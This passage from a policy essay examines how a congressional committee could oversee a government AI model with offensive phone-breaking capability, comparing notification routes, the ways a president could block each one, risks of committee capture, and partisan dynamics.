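An engineer who objected could use the project's dissent channel. Hastings-Woodhouse wants this channel to resolve disputes as well as record them, and would give the engineer a representative to preserve anonymity. That would help if a manager ignored a warning, but not much here, because the order came from the top and the people resolving the dispute would have received it too. The engineer would need a lawful route to the committee.

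The board could refuse to let the project connect the model to outside networks. The president might then dismiss its members, but the dismissals would at least be visible, and the committee would ask why. The board might instead agree with the president that as few people as possible should know about the model. That argument is sometimes right, because news of the model could lead foreign governments to change their phones, and a leak would be more likely if 18 legislators and their staff knew as well as the 40 readers.

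How fast the committee learned of the capability would depend on the route.

| Route to the committee | Likely time | How a president could block it |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic copy of test results | Hours | Have staff skip the test, or record the result as too minor to report |
| Written notice that the statute requires | Days | Order the director not to send it |
| Complaint to an inspector general | Weeks | Withhold the complaint or dismiss the inspector general |
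| Regular quarterly report | Up to three months | Have officials leave the result out |
| Subpoena that ends in court | Months or years | Appeal |

An earlier warning system for intelligence shows that notifying the committee within hours is realistic. The United States set up the Critical Information Communications system in 1959 to send urgent threats to the president and other senior officials. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that in its first year, the system cut the time such news took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. By 1979 the National Security Agency was using an automated system to deliver each message to every recipient at once. If a similar system sent test results to both the White House and the committee's secure office, the committee would learn of the phone-breaking model at about the same time as the president. Anyone who wanted to prevent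 that would have to interfere with the system, and might leave evidence.

*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) proposes requiring governments to notify a legislative committee in writing within 72 hours of authorising the offensive use of any cyber weapon that acts without human approval of each attack. For the phone-breaking model, the 72 hours would start too late, because the president could keep the capability secret for months before authorising anyone to use it. They should start when the engineers confirm the result.

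They also suggest how a committee could catch a false notice. Officials can easily write a misleading summary, so the committee would have the right to question the technical staff in closed session. Several engineers would struggle to keep a false story consistent under repeated questioning. The idea is plausible, but Malik and colleagues know of no direct test of it in secret oversight.

Malik and colleagues compared oversight bodies in six democracies and found that at most one could lawfully receive the notice they propose, because laws that give legislators access to secrets often exclude particular ongoing operations. American law does require presidents to report covert actions to the intelligence committees. In extraordinary circumstances, a president may first tell only the "Gang of Eight", the four leaders of the two houses and the senior member from each party on both intelligence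 committees. An AI statute could allow a similar limited notice for a few days, giving a president who fears leaks a lawful alternative to telling nobody.

Congress has already tried slower ways of getting information from the executive branch. In August 2019 an intelligence employee filed a complaint about Trump's dealings with Ukraine. The acting Director of National Intelligence withheld it, and the congressional committees learned of it from the inspector general. They received it about six weeks after it was filed. In January 2025 Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice required by law. Subpoenas can take far longer. The House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Donald McGahn, a former White House lawyer, in April 2019 and did not hear his testimony until June 2021.

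Once the committee knew, it could summon the director within days and tell the leaders of both houses. It could attach a condition to the next spending bill or oppose renewing the project's authority. The Constitution also protects its members from prosecution for what they say in Congress, and in 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read parts of the Pentagon Papers into a subcommittee's record. But the president could have started using the model on the first evening, before the committee knew. The committee could shorten that use, and the prospect of discovery might discourage it, but only the engineers and the officials who control the model could refuse to begin.

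### Capture, small numbers and party loyalty

Critics can point to the uranium miners as evidence that a specialised committee may protect a programme instead of the people it harms. AI adds a commercial pressure that was weaker in 1947. Moran writes that six of the largest technology companies together employ one lobbyist for every 1.5 members of Congress, or more than 350 in total. If one committee handled every AI bill, they could all concentrate on its 18 members.

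Congress could reduce this risk by rotating members, as Eugene McCarthy suggested in 1956, and by forbidding the committee from promoting AI. It could also follow Hickenlooper and Van Hollen in leaving the existing committees with some authority, so that people whose warnings were ignored by one committee could go to another. Rotation would lose experience, and sharing authority would weaken the committee's hold over officials. These drawbacks seem acceptable if the aim is to restrain a president, because a president who won over a committee with sole authority would face no other overseer.

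Sharing the secrets with only a few legislators also lets a president brief that small group and then tell everyone else that Congress knows. In July 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, one of the few legislators who knew about the National Security Agency's surveillance without warrants, wrote by hand to Vice President Dick Cheney that he could not properly evaluate it because he could not consult staff or lawyers. The public learned of the programme from a newspaper more than two years later. Members of an AI committee would need the right to bring their own cleared experts to every briefing, and a way to take a dispute to a closed session of their whole chamber. More people would know the secrets, and some would leak. The atomic committee's good record suggests that Congress can manage this, although that committee had fewer staff and rivals to worry about.

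Party loyalty may be the hardest objection to answer. In 2027 a Democratic Congress will face a Republican president and will have strong reasons to investigate. Hakeem Jeffries, who is about to become Speaker, has already promised an inquiry into the chip company Nvidia and the Commerce Department. But when one party holds the White House and both houses of Congress, a committee might have ten members from the president's party and eight from the other, and the majority could decline to ask what the model can do.

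Gallego's proposal for shared leadership would help, but an evenly split committee can't issue a subpoena if one side refuses. Giving investigative rights to a minority of members would be more useful. A 1928 law already lets any seven members of the main House oversight committee request information from an agency, although whether they can enforce the request in court is unsettled. An AI statute could let any five committee members see any test result, question any engineer in closed session, and send the committee's own experts to examine a model.

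Members might use these rights for party advantage. Hickenlooper's letter recommends a select committee partly for "positioning Democrats as the party Americans trust", and Republicans could reasonably question whether its inquiries would be fair. Equal rights for both parties would partly address that concern, since Republicans would have the same access under a Democratic president. At least some people outside the president's party would then learn the facts, but cutting off funding would still require a majority.
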